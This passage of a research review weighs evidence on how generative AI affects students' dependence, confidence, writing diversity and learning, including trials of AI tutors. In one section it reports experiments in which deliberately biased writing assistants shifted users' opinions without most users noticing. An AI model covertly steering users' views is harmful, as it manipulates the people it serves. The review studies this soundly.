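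*From Tool to Crutch* reports a study of this kind, in which researchers surveyed 356 PhD students at nine Chinese universities three times between March 2024 and January 2025. Students who were one standard deviation more dependent than others later scored about 0.2 SD lower on self-efficacy and reported less innovation in their research. The published abstract gives no result for the reverse effect, so it supports only half of the cycle.

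The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This doesn't contradict the previous study, which measured confidence rather than anxiety and depression. The two studies could each show part of a cycle, although neither found a complete one.

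Both findings may partly reflect lasting differences between students. A perfectionist, for example, may doubt their own work and seek reassurance from AI all year, without either habit causing the other. In standard cross-lagged models, such differences can look like changes within a student, as Du and Yu (2026) point out in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*.

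*How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, a diary study of Chinese design students, reduces this problem by comparing each student with their own usual level over 14 teaching days. Students were slightly more confident the day after they used AI more than usual, and they used slightly more AI the day after they felt more confident than usual. This is also a cycle, but one in which AI use and confidence rise together. The effects were very small (standardised coefficients of 0.04 and 0.06).

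Students with more everyday hassles used AI more and were less confident on average, which fits the idea that struggling students turn to AI. But the link between using AI and feeling more confident the next day was stronger for these students, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a harmful cycle.

The diary study doesn't refute the study of PhD students, because it measured use instead of dependence and lasted only a few weeks. Students could gain a little confidence with each assignment they finish using AI while slowly losing the ability to finish one alone. Wang and colleagues cite research by Jia and others on this possibility, which they call false self-efficacy. A confidence questionnaire can't distinguish false self-efficacy from real progress, so these studies would be much more informative if they also tested what students could do without AI.

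### What happened when the AI prompts stopped

An older experiment, *Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024), tested whether students would keep up the good habits an AI had encouraged after it was taken away. The 1,625 students, in ten courses, were giving one another feedback. For four weeks, software checked their comments and prompted them to improve any that were too general or lacked detail. The software used techniques such as fixed rules and comparisons with a student's earlier comments, and was not a chatbot.

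The researchers then divided the students into four groups for another four weeks. One group kept the prompts, another lost them, a third got a self-monitoring checklist instead, and the fourth got both. Students who lost the prompts struggled to give feedback of the same quality. The checklist only partly made up for the loss, and adding it to the prompts brought no improvement. Darvishi and colleagues concluded that students tended to rely on the AI instead of learning from it.

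The experiment is good evidence that four weeks of prompts did not teach students to do without them. It is weaker evidence that the prompts reduced their agency. Every group received prompts at the start, so we can't tell whether the students who lost them had become worse at giving feedback or had just gone back to their old standard. The later fact-checking experiment with Althea included a group that never used the AI, and the AI's users judged new claims about as well as that group did.

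Giving feedback is also only a small part of learner agency. PsyPost's *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it* notes that the results might differ for other learning tasks.

*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, in INSEAD Knowledge, describes research that looks more directly at students' own decisions about when to ask for help. Learners trained with an AI tutor that gave tips at key moments, and some could also request help whenever they wanted. On-demand help could lead to over-use and weaker learning, even when learners knew that asking for it was bad for them. More choice therefore does not guarantee more agency, since students also need the self-control to follow their own plans. The participants in the fraction experiments who gave up sooner after losing their chatbot may have had a similar problem, if the effect lasts.

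### Asking for answers or for explanations

Chat logs record what students ask for, so researchers don't have to rely on students' memory or candour. In *RelianceScope*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a way to classify these requests and tried it on a university programming course. They also recorded changes to the students' code, which showed what each student did with the chatbot's reply.

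| Level of engagement | Asking for help | Using the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | Requests the code, or pastes in the assignment instructions | Copies the code |
| Active | Asks what a particular function does | Changes the code, or asks what part of it means |
| Constructive | Asks for a hint, or an example without the full code | Writes new code using the chatbot's guidance |

Jin and colleagues analyzed the logs of 79 students who had 20 minutes to build a to-do list application. They divided the logs into 427 segments, each about one piece of knowledge. In 44% of the segments, students were passive both in asking for help and in using it. In 46 segments, they pasted the instructions into the chatbot and then pasted its reply into their code.

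The true share of passive use in the class was probably higher. Jin and colleagues left out 11 logs in which students had pasted in code from elsewhere, presumably from another chatbot. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, theirs also had instructions not to give full answers at once.

Most of the students said in a survey that they were careful to limit their reliance on AI. Some may have overstated how careful they were, but others did not know how to ask for less help. Of the 91 students in the course, 17 reported difficulty deciding what to ask or how to ask it. Some of them asked broad questions because they could not pinpoint what they didn't understand, and received more of the solution than they wanted. These students had a goal of their own but lacked the skill to pursue it, so a passive request doesn't always mean that a student has stopped caring about learning.

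The logs also raise doubts about questionnaires, because how actively students worked with the chatbot had no clear relationship to how they rated their own confidence, motivation or metacognition. Students did not rely on the chatbot less for material they had shown they knew in a short test beforehand. Jin and colleagues worry that students were not saving their effort for what they still had to learn. However, the test had only one multiple-choice question on each piece of knowledge, so some students may have known less than their results suggested.

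In 46% of segments, students' engagement when asking for help differed from their engagement when using the reply. One student repeatedly pasted in the instructions, which looks like pure answer-seeking, but then wrote the code independently. Students who did this more often tended to score higher on the final test, while those who asked specific questions and then copied the replies tended to score lower. Jin and colleagues don't draw firm conclusions from this because the other seven combinations of asking and using showed no clear relationship with scores.

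In April 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, published a much larger analysis based only on conversations, using more than half a million from accounts with university email addresses. In nearly half of them, the user sought an answer or a finished piece of work directly, with little back-and-forth. Some of these direct requests were for explanations, and the figure doesn't separate them from requests for answers. Heavy users also contribute many conversations, so the figure doesn't measure the share of students who are dependent. Anthropic could not see whether users copied the replies or worked from them, and the findings are more than a year and a half old.

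### Can AI make students more independent?

AI may also strengthen agency by helping students begin work they would otherwise avoid. *The influence of generative artificial intelligence support* (2026) describes a "psychological benefit" pattern, in which AI support is linked to students' emotional well-being through greater self-efficacy. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and Wang in which students who were more accepting of AI were more confident and less anxious about writing, and better able to use feedback. These results do not establish that AI builds confidence, because confident students may simply be more willing to use it. The surveys linking AI to anxiety have the same weakness.

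The finding that students enjoyed learning more when they used AI is more reliable, because it comes from the randomised experiment at Middlebury. Enjoyment might encourage students to study more on their own, but an experiment with two short sessions can't show whether it does.

Students can also use AI in ways that require them to make more decisions. *Learning-centred use of generative AI and later academic functioning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines learning-centred use as keeping to the task, checking the AI's output and not letting it replace one's own work. A student who works this way has to decide what help to ask for, whether to believe it and when to stop. Zhao and colleagues argue that how often students use AI does not show whether they use it this way.

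A student who can get an explanation from AI late at night also depends less on teachers, parents and friends. This helps students who have nobody to ask, but it may only replace one helper with another. If AI were making students more independent, they should need less help as they learned, and their requests should become more specific. Jin and colleagues found little sign of this, as students who began with passive requests tended to keep making them, but 20 minutes is too short to expect much change. To find out whether students become more independent, researchers would have to follow the same students' chat logs for at least a term and test the students without AI during that time.

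## Does AI make students write and think alike?

AI help tends to make people's ideas and wording somewhat more alike. The effect looks smaller in the largest review than in an earlier one, and a randomised experiment on college students' essays found no effect. Other experiments show that a writing assistant with a built-in slant can shift its users' opinions.

There are two reasons to expect AI to make students write and think more alike. First, a language model writes by choosing likely continuations, so it tends to produce common phrasing and obvious ideas. Second, millions of students consult the same few models, whereas their friends, parents and library books differ from student to student. Favero and colleagues count conformity among the harms to agency and argue that ready-made answers nudge students towards standard reasoning.

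Suppose 200 students choose among ten equally popular theses about *Hamlet*. Two students picked at random will have the same thesis about 10% of the time. If half the students instead use a thesis from a chatbot, and it gives them all the same one of the ten, the figure rises to about 32%.

Having students use different chatbots may not make their work much more varied. KQED's *The AI 'Hivemind'* reports on a study in which more than 70 language models gave similar answers to brainstorming and creative-writing prompts. It also describes how Bruce Maxwell, a computer science professor at Northeastern University, kept noticing the same phrases, and even the same commas, while grading exams for an online course.

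### How software measures similarity

To measure how alike two texts are, researchers usually start by having a model turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They treat each list as an arrow and compare the directions of the two arrows. The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Software calculates it by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists, adding the results, and dividing the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths.

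Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and most have no plain meaning. In this invented example, each of three *Hamlet* essays has only four numbers, one for how much it discusses each theme.

| Essay | Revenge | Madness | Politics | Indecision, before and after AI | Mark, before and after AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0, then 3 | 60, then 66 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0, then 3 | 62, then 67 |
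| Third | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0, then 3 | 58, then 65 |

Before the students use AI, the products for the first two essays are 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 9. Each arrow's length is the square root of 18 (16 + 1 + 1), so the two lengths multiply to 18, and the similarity is 9/18, or 0.50. The other two pairs give the same result.

Each student then asks a chatbot how to improve the essay, and it suggests that all three add a section on Hamlet's indecision. Every essay keeps its original material and gets a better mark, but the similarity of each pair rises to 18/27, or 0.67. A teacher who marks the essays one at a time sees that each has improved, but not that they have become more alike.

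In the Middlebury experiment, Contractor and Reyes found an average similarity score of 0.79 between essays answering the same question, 0.72 between essays answering different questions on the same topic, and 0.16 between essays on different topics. A change of a few hundredths can therefore be meaningful, since the gap between answering the same question and answering different questions on the same topic was only 0.07.

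### Better stories that resemble one another

The best-known experiment is now mainly of historical interest. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

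Raters judged stories 5.4% more novel when the writer could request one AI idea, and 8.1% more novel when the writer could request five, than stories people wrote alone. Nearly all of the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand. The stories also became more alike, and letting writers choose among five ideas did little to prevent this. On a 100-point scale, similarity to the average story in the same group rose by 0.9 points with one idea and 0.7 with five. The stories people wrote alone covered a range of only 8.1 points, so the rise was about a tenth of that range.

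Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using AI while readers as a group get a narrower choice of stories.

Meta-analyses have found that AI help makes people's ideas less diverse, but their estimates of the size of the effect differ. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that people with AI help produced more creative work than people without it, by 0.27 SD, but less diverse ideas, by 0.86 SD. The diversity figure comes from only six experiments in four studies, and leaving out one outlier lowers it to 0.66 SD. One of the four studies also appears to have compared stories by people with stories by AI models, which would not test the effect of AI help.

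*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) used much more data, 61 effect sizes from 19 studies, and found a small effect that publication bias did not explain. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports the effect as 0.33 SD. At that size, a text written with AI would be more typical of its group than one written without it about 59 times in 100, compared with 73 times for an effect of 0.86.

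### What happened to students' essays?

The Middlebury experiment is the closest of these to ordinary coursework, and it found no convergence. Access to AI raised the quality of the first essays by 0.34 SD and greatly increased the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated. But the average similarity between essays rose by only 0.003. By comparison, essays on the same question were 0.07 more similar than essays on different questions. The essays students wrote alone a week later were no more alike either.

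Contractor and Reyes suggest that their essay questions allowed many good answers, while brainstorming tasks draw people towards the same AI suggestions. De Rooij and Biskjaer similarly found stronger convergence when a task limited the range of suitable ideas. But Doshi and Hauser's writers also had plenty of freedom, and their stories did converge. Perhaps the Middlebury essays had little room to become more alike. Students assigned the same topic received the same introductory reading, and their essays resembled it closely with or without AI. Most students who used AI also did much of the writing themselves.

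If students had AI write everything, the loss of variety could be much larger. In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev analysed 2,200 college admission essays and measured how much new material each additional essay added. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), human essays added two to eight times as much diversity as GPT-4's. This comparison represents the extreme case, in which every applicant has AI write the whole essay.

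In a much larger study, *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared real personal statements from 372,793 applicants, some written before ChatGPT's release and some after. The later essays used more varied words, but their ideas were less varied, both within each essay and between applicants. Raters still judged the later essays more creative, mostly because of the varied vocabulary, even when they considered many essays together. Admissions officers may therefore not notice that applicants' ideas have become more alike, even though they read hundreds of essays.

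With so many essays, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so significance doesn't show that the change was large. But the evidence that AI caused it is fairly good. *Impersonal Statements*, an earlier version of the research, reports checks that ruled out existing trends and the pandemic. In controlled experiments, students supplied essays from before 2022 and used AI to revise them or write new ones. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, reports that both methods produced the same pattern of varied words and less distinctive ideas, but that the revised essays stayed more distinctive than those AI wrote from scratch.

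Before-and-after comparisons need to account for earlier trends. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a leading conference on how people use computers. The share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020 and was between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025. The rise began before ChatGPT was available, and the share fell back to 0.39% in 2026, when AI use was presumably highest, so comparing only the averages could lead a researcher to blame ChatGPT by mistake.

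Evidence from real courses mostly shows that students' writing has changed, not that it has become more alike. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Mak and Walasek, who found that eight words associated with ChatGPT, including "delve" and "crucial", became much more common in student reports between 2023 and 2024. In *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025), the average answer in an online course grew from 151 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words) after ChatGPT's release. The answers also became less alike in length, with the standard deviation rising from 104 to 171 tokens.

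### Style, structure and culture

AI editing seems to make style more uniform even when it preserves the content. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts and used language models to polish and rewrite some of them. The main content survived, but the variance in the complexity of the writing fell by 21 to 50% (11 to 29% in standard deviations). Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) adds that the researchers inferred writers' personal traits less accurately from the edited texts.

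When AI makes writing more uniform, some students move further from their own style than others. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment in which 118 Indian and American participants wrote about their own cultural practices, some with an AI that suggested text as they typed. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more Western. They also saved the Americans more effort, so the Indian participants gave up more of their own style for a smaller benefit. In Moon, Kushlev and colleagues' study of admission essays, the changes were likewise strongest among minority applicants.

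In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) studied the structure of essays instead of their style. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college, and had GPT-5 score the results. When the prompt simply asked for an improved essay, scores for logical connections rose from 2.1 to 4.1 on a five-point scale for the weakest third of essays and from 3.5 to 4.1 for the strongest third, so the original gap of 1.4 points almost disappeared.

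However, the AI rewrites varied more than the original essays in how many viewpoints they considered. Variance in the depth of argument fell by 47% with the plain request, but rose by 89% when the prompt asked for a stronger argument with counterarguments and rebuttals.

This is weak evidence about how students think, despite the paper's title. No students did any of the rewriting, and two essays with the same score for logical connections can argue opposite positions. Most teachers would also like their weakest writers to learn to connect their paragraphs, although here the AI did it for them.

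The review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that AI could narrow people's perspectives and reasoning as well as their language. It also notes that developers increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote, which could reinforce the effect. The review acknowledges that much is still unknown. An essay polished by AI shows how the text changed, but researchers have to question the writer to learn whether the writer's views changed too.

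### Can a writing assistant change what students believe?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that the researchers had set to argue one side. The assistant influenced the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. Most participants did not notice the slant, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

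A follow-up in *Science Advances* in 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested 2,582 people in two experiments. The topics included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and, more relevantly for schools, standardised testing. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point towards the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5. This is an eighth of the distance between the extremes, a large shift for one short writing task.

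Warnings about the bias, before or after the task, did not prevent the shift. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also had more effect than ready-written arguments. According to the article, the researchers' explanation is that people persuade themselves when they write a biased view in their own text. But Particle.news reports that people who did not accept the suggestions shifted too. If so, self-persuasion can't be the whole explanation, and reading a suggestion while writing a sentence may be enough to change someone's view.

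These experiments show that AI can influence opinions, but not that it makes them more alike. If everyone in a class moved half a point in the same direction, the students would disagree as much as before. Opinions would converge if students on opposite sides moved towards the middle, or if those furthest from the AI's view moved most. The slants were also deliberate, and an ordinary chatbot may have a weaker slant, or may agree with whatever the student already thinks, which would preserve disagreement.

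AI may instead lead students to express no opinion. In an experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), extensive use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. For example, if 20% of essays were neutral without AI, about 34% would be neutral with heavy use. Heavy users were also more likely to say that the essay was not in their own voice, so some may have held an opinion that the essay did not express. People with no strong opinion may also be more willing to let AI write the essay.

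### Does the similarity last after the AI is gone?

The evidence about lasting effects is thin and inconsistent. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gave 61 college students creative tasks every day for a week, such as listing unusual uses for a pen. About half had ChatGPT on days two to six. On day seven everyone worked without it, and the students who had used ChatGPT were no more creative than the others. A month after the experiment, their ideas for using a sponge were still more alike than the control group's, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33. The two groups had been almost equal on the first day.

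Sixty-one students are too few to establish that five days with a chatbot narrowed students' ideas for a month. Each student's answers are compared with those of many others, so the comparisons are not independent, and a few students with similar ideas could raise the average similarity. The paper's results for the final test are also inconsistent. One table shows nearly equal novelty scores for the two groups, but another shows a significant difference in favour of the students who had used ChatGPT.

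*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) also found a lasting effect. People given AI-generated strategies for a brainstorming task produced less diverse ideas while they had the strategies and afterwards. De Rooij and Biskjaer conclude from their review that convergence may persist. The Middlebury students showed no convergence a week later, but they had used AI for at most 35 minutes and had not converged in the first place, so their result is weak evidence of how quickly such an effect would fade.

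None of these studies followed students through an ordinary course to see whether their ideas stayed similar once they stopped using AI. The opinion experiments are limited too, because they surveyed people soon after the writing task and did not focus on students.

### Is convergence always a loss, and can it be prevented?

Some convergence is improvement, as when many students reach the same correct answer. Inoshita and colleagues make this point about logical connections in essays, where strengthening the weakest essays makes them more like the rest but may be good for education.

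This defence works less well for ideas. A personal statement is meant to show how one applicant differs from another, so there is no correct version for applicants to move towards. A literature teacher who sets an essay on *Hamlet* usually wants students to find and defend their own reading. A student who accepts the chatbot's thesis misses that practice, even if no one else in the class has used the same thesis.

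Researchers have tested several ways to restore variety, mostly outside classrooms. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving AI a range of personas can reduce the convergence of people's ideas. Developers can also raise a model's temperature, which makes its word choice more random. Neuroscience News reports that this makes answers more diverse but lowers their quality. Inoshita and colleagues' prompt about counterarguments made the depth of arguments more varied, but logical connections still converged. If a whole class used the same prompt, the essays might also contain the same counterarguments, which the study's scores would not measure.

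Students may do better if they settle on an idea before they open the chatbot. In the admission-essay experiments, essays that AI revised stayed more distinctive than essays it wrote from scratch, which gives this some support. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely varied the stage at which a person contributes, or checked whether the contribution survives later rounds of AI editing. A school could test this cheaply by randomly assigning classes to choose a thesis before or after they consult a chatbot, then comparing the essays with one another as well as marking them.

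## Which kinds of AI help and which teaching practices avoid the harm?

AI tutors have helped most where teachers made working with the AI the main task of a lesson, and have done little where students could ignore it. The trials show less clearly which features of a tutor matter, because most tested several features together. Schools are also turning to supervised exams, oral assessment and lessons about AI's mistakes, though support for these comes more from reasoning than from experiments.

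### Four trials of AI tutors

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues built an AI tutor for a Harvard physics course. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported on it before the full study came out in 2025. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a mode of Google's chatbot that asks guiding questions and rarely gives solutions. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy that also withholds answers. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a chatbot on course websites at the University of Maryland.

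| Trial | Students | How they used the AI | Comparison | Outcome | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harvard | 194 physics undergraduates, two lessons | It taught one of the lessons | A lesson in an active-learning class | Test straight afterwards | About twice the learning gain |
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8, eight weeks | In pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | Usual lessons | Maths test from an outside company | +0.26 SD |
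| Tennessee | Students below grade level in 18 middle schools, two years | Optional chat beside maths exercises, in supervised sessions | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | Standardised maths test | +0.06 SD per school year |
| Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates, one semester | Optional chatbot on the course website | The same or similar courses without it | Final grades | −0.29 SD (−0.37 SD within the same course) |

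### Was the AI part of the lesson?

In the Sierra Leone study, using the AI was part of the lessons. Teachers introduced a goal, had students work on it in pairs with Gemini, led a class discussion and then summed up. In each pair, one student typed while the other took notes, and they swapped roles each lesson. The researchers had asked for 12 hours of use over eight weeks, and 69% of students reached that.

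In Tennessee, students could complete their exercises without opening the tutor, Khanmigo. Almost all of them (96%) tried it, but in the second year the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or low-effort replies such as "idk".

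The small gain in Tennessee therefore probably came from doing more practice. Students averaged about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, and each hour raised their scores by an estimated 0.007 SD. A separate study of Khan Academy without AI found an average gain of 0.005 SD an hour, and 0.009 in the classrooms where students mastered the most skills per hour of practice. Among the students with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills improved more. Students who chatted with it more did not improve more after the researchers controlled for skills mastered.

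In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, focuses on a larger figure from the same trial, a gain of 0.14 SD. This is the estimated effect of taking part for all of the second year, when students practised more. The estimate is legitimate, but it covers the whole programme, so the gain can't be credited to the AI. The first-year gain was much smaller (0.02 SD), and the estimate for both years together was not statistically significant by the usual threshold.

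The Tennessee programme's effect of 0.06 SD is a little smaller than the median of 0.10 SD that Contractor and Reyes cite across 747 randomised trials in education. It is still worth having, because the programme costs only about $15 per student per year.

### Did the Maryland chatbot lower grades?

Few students used the chatbot in the Maryland study, whose result looks like the strongest evidence of harm in the table. Bartanen, an education professor who examined the paper in detail, quotes its finding that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the chatbot, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the chatbot affected only the students who used it, their scores would have had to fall by an average of about 1.9 SD, or 29 marks on an exam with a standard deviation of 15, to lower the overall average by 0.29 SD.

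The tool also did little tutoring. Instructors could set it to give answers or to guide students towards them, but it gave answers by default, and only two instructors were using the guiding mode at the end of the semester. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

The chatbot could also have lowered grades if students took it as official permission to use AI and did more of their coursework with other chatbots. Liu, Sweet and colleagues say readers should take the wider AI environment into account. But students who outsource homework usually get better marks for it, as they did in the Chinese county, and homework marks in Maryland stayed the same or fell.

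Chance is a simpler explanation. The researchers randomly assigned 30 instructors, not individual students, so a few strict markers in the chatbot group could noticeably lower its average. The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gave only the larger loss of 0.37 SD, from sections of the same course. The newest version adds the loss of 0.29 SD across all courses, which is not significant at the usual threshold.

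The chatbot classes also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments (by 0.90 SD). This deserves a follow-up, but so few students used the chatbot that the difference is as hard to explain as the fall in grades.

### What were the other students doing?

The Harvard study compared AI with a strong alternative, which Oreopoulos and Low describe as well-designed active learning rather than an ordinary lecture. Each student experienced both methods, which controls for many differences between students. The researchers had also written instructions for the AI for each lesson. But students were tested immediately, and two physics lessons can't show what would happen over a semester, once the novelty has worn off.

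In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, the comparison was with ordinary lessons. Google & Fab AI equate the gain of 0.26 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. This implies that students in comparable countries typically gain only 0.15 to 0.2 SD in a year, which is why the figure in years is so large.

The classes with Gemini also had tablets or computers, pair work and a fixed lesson structure. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but the comparison classes did not get the lessons that the training was designed for. The groups therefore differed in both the tool and the teaching, as in the ChatGPT studies that Lawson and colleagues examined. Google was also testing its own product, although the outside company that scored the tests did not know which students had used Gemini.

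Two other trials of tutors show how much the comparison matters:

- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found that British students preparing for GCSE science exams scored 0.33 SD higher with an AI tutor called Medly than with their usual revision. Usual revision may involve very little work. About 31% of the students also missed the final test, and more of them came from the comparison group.
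- *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones on the GRE, an American test for graduate school, and found equivalent gains. Its AI tutors needed only two prompts each, one for planning lessons and one for teaching.

### What does the AI add to the same software?

A fairer test gives both groups identical materials and changes only the AI. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues did this in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), with more than 6,000 middle-school students in the same Tennessee district. Students spent one maths period on NUMI, a practice website with videos, exercises and worked solutions. A randomly chosen group also had an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers and guided them after mistakes. Separately, the researchers required some students to get three questions in a row right before moving on.

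Students with the AI completed about one question fewer in the first exercise, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. About a week later, everyone took a short test. Among students who had faced the three-in-a-row rule, those with the AI scored about three percentage points higher on material from the first exercise. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is about as large as the benefit of the practice itself.

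The rule gave students a reason to understand the AI's help, because after getting past one question they still had to solve the next. By itself, the rule achieved little. It led students to complete 4.6 more questions in the first exercise but only 1.2 more correctly, and it brought no clear gain a week later.

### Which design choices have evidence behind them?

**Giving hints before answers** is the most popular guardrail, but the evidence for it is modest. In Turkey, students with hints did no better on the exam than those with textbooks, and not reliably better than those with the plain chatbot. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found an overall benefit, and some of its instructors built tutors that withheld final answers, or study aids that made students practise before seeing the answers. However, 25 classes used AI to explain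 course material and answer questions about things like deadlines, while 19 used it for guided reasoning, so the trial doesn't show that hints alone produced the benefit.

In the 2023 experiment by Kumar and others, people learned more mathematics when they tried a problem before getting help. Requiring students to read before using AI seems to work less well. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study economics for an exam with prize money. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after a period of reading alone, and others could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read first.

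If the two AI groups were the same size, those figures imply a gain of about 0.34 SD with unrestricted access and 0.13 SD with delayed access. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, a summary of the study, says students who had to wait sent their questions in bursts. A student confused by the second paragraph may get little from reading the next ten without help.

These results are compatible, because students have to produce something when they try a problem but not when they read. A designer who wants the benefit of a first attempt should ask for an answer instead of imposing a delay. Many tutors do neither. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes one at a Canadian university, CourseChat, which offers hints in its quizzes but shows the explanation to anyone who skips the question. Shapiro and Lindemann have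 not yet measured its effect on learning.

**Questions in place of explanations.** Guided Learning and Khanmigo both ask students questions, yet only one of their two trials found a sizeable effect. In Sierra Leone, 76% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions. In Tennessee, the most common type of student message (39%) was a short answer to Khanmigo's questions without any reasoning. Those students may have been making little effort, or short answers may be how people respond to a tutor that asks one small question at a time. None of the four trials tested whether questions teach more than explanations, which would require assigning students to the same AI with different instructions.

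Good teachers give less help as a student improves, which educators call fading. A tutor might show a complete solution to the first problem, leave the last step of the second to the student, and give no help with the fifth. None of the four trials tested this. In Darvishi and colleagues' experiment, the prompts stopped all at once, and the quality of students' feedback dropped. Fading the prompts might have prevented the drop or only delayed it.

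### Will students stay with a tutor that withholds answers?

The large AI companies now offer tutoring modes in their ordinary chatbots, but students usually have to turn them on, so a student who only wants the answer can leave them off. For example, USC Upstate, an American university, tells its students to type "Turn on Study Mode" to have ChatGPT coach them through problems step by step.

The Sierra Leone trial removed that choice by locking every account to Guided Learning. Conversations in which students mainly wanted a solution fell from 25% of messages in the first week to about 1% in the eighth. Students seem to have learned that asking for answers didn't work, though their teachers also wrote the opening prompts and walked round the room. The trial is good evidence for Gemini's tutoring mode under those conditions, but not for what happens at home, where a student can leave the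 mode or open a different chatbot.

Some students look elsewhere for help. In Jin and colleagues' programming class, 11 students pasted in outside code during a 20-minute task. The share could be much higher during a long evening of homework.

Students can also ignore the tutor altogether, and making it easier to reach may not change that. In January 2026, Khan Academy began opening Khanmigo automatically beside each exercise. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor works for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way."

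Adult support can slightly increase how much pupils use an AI program. In two trials with elementary pupils, *Access is Not Enough* (2026) added a human tutor to keep children engaged with an AI-based literacy program. Without the tutor, nearly half the children never used the program, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. The tutor added one to four minutes a week, but reading did not improve.

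Students may learn more from an AI tutor when teachers choose the problems. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths tutor that 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona could speak to in several languages. Teachers chose the problems, and half the students solved at least two a week. Those students scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. The researchers did not assign anyone to use it, so the keener students may have improved for other reasons.

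### Who gains and who loses?

In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained most. The researchers estimate that a student who began one standard deviation (SD) above the middle gained about 0.45 SD, while one who began one SD below gained 0.06 SD. Stronger readers did not benefit more, which counts against the idea that weaker students gained less because they could not read Gemini's replies. Perhaps students need to know some mathematics to answer guiding questions about it.

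The results also differed sharply by grade. Eighth-graders with Gemini finished about 0.35 SD ahead of the comparison group, while seventh-graders finished 0.08 SD behind, so the average of 0.26 SD describes neither grade well. The grade 7 loss is statistically significant, but with only 16 classrooms it may be less certain than it looks, like the loss in Turkey. The difference between the grades is still too large to dismiss.

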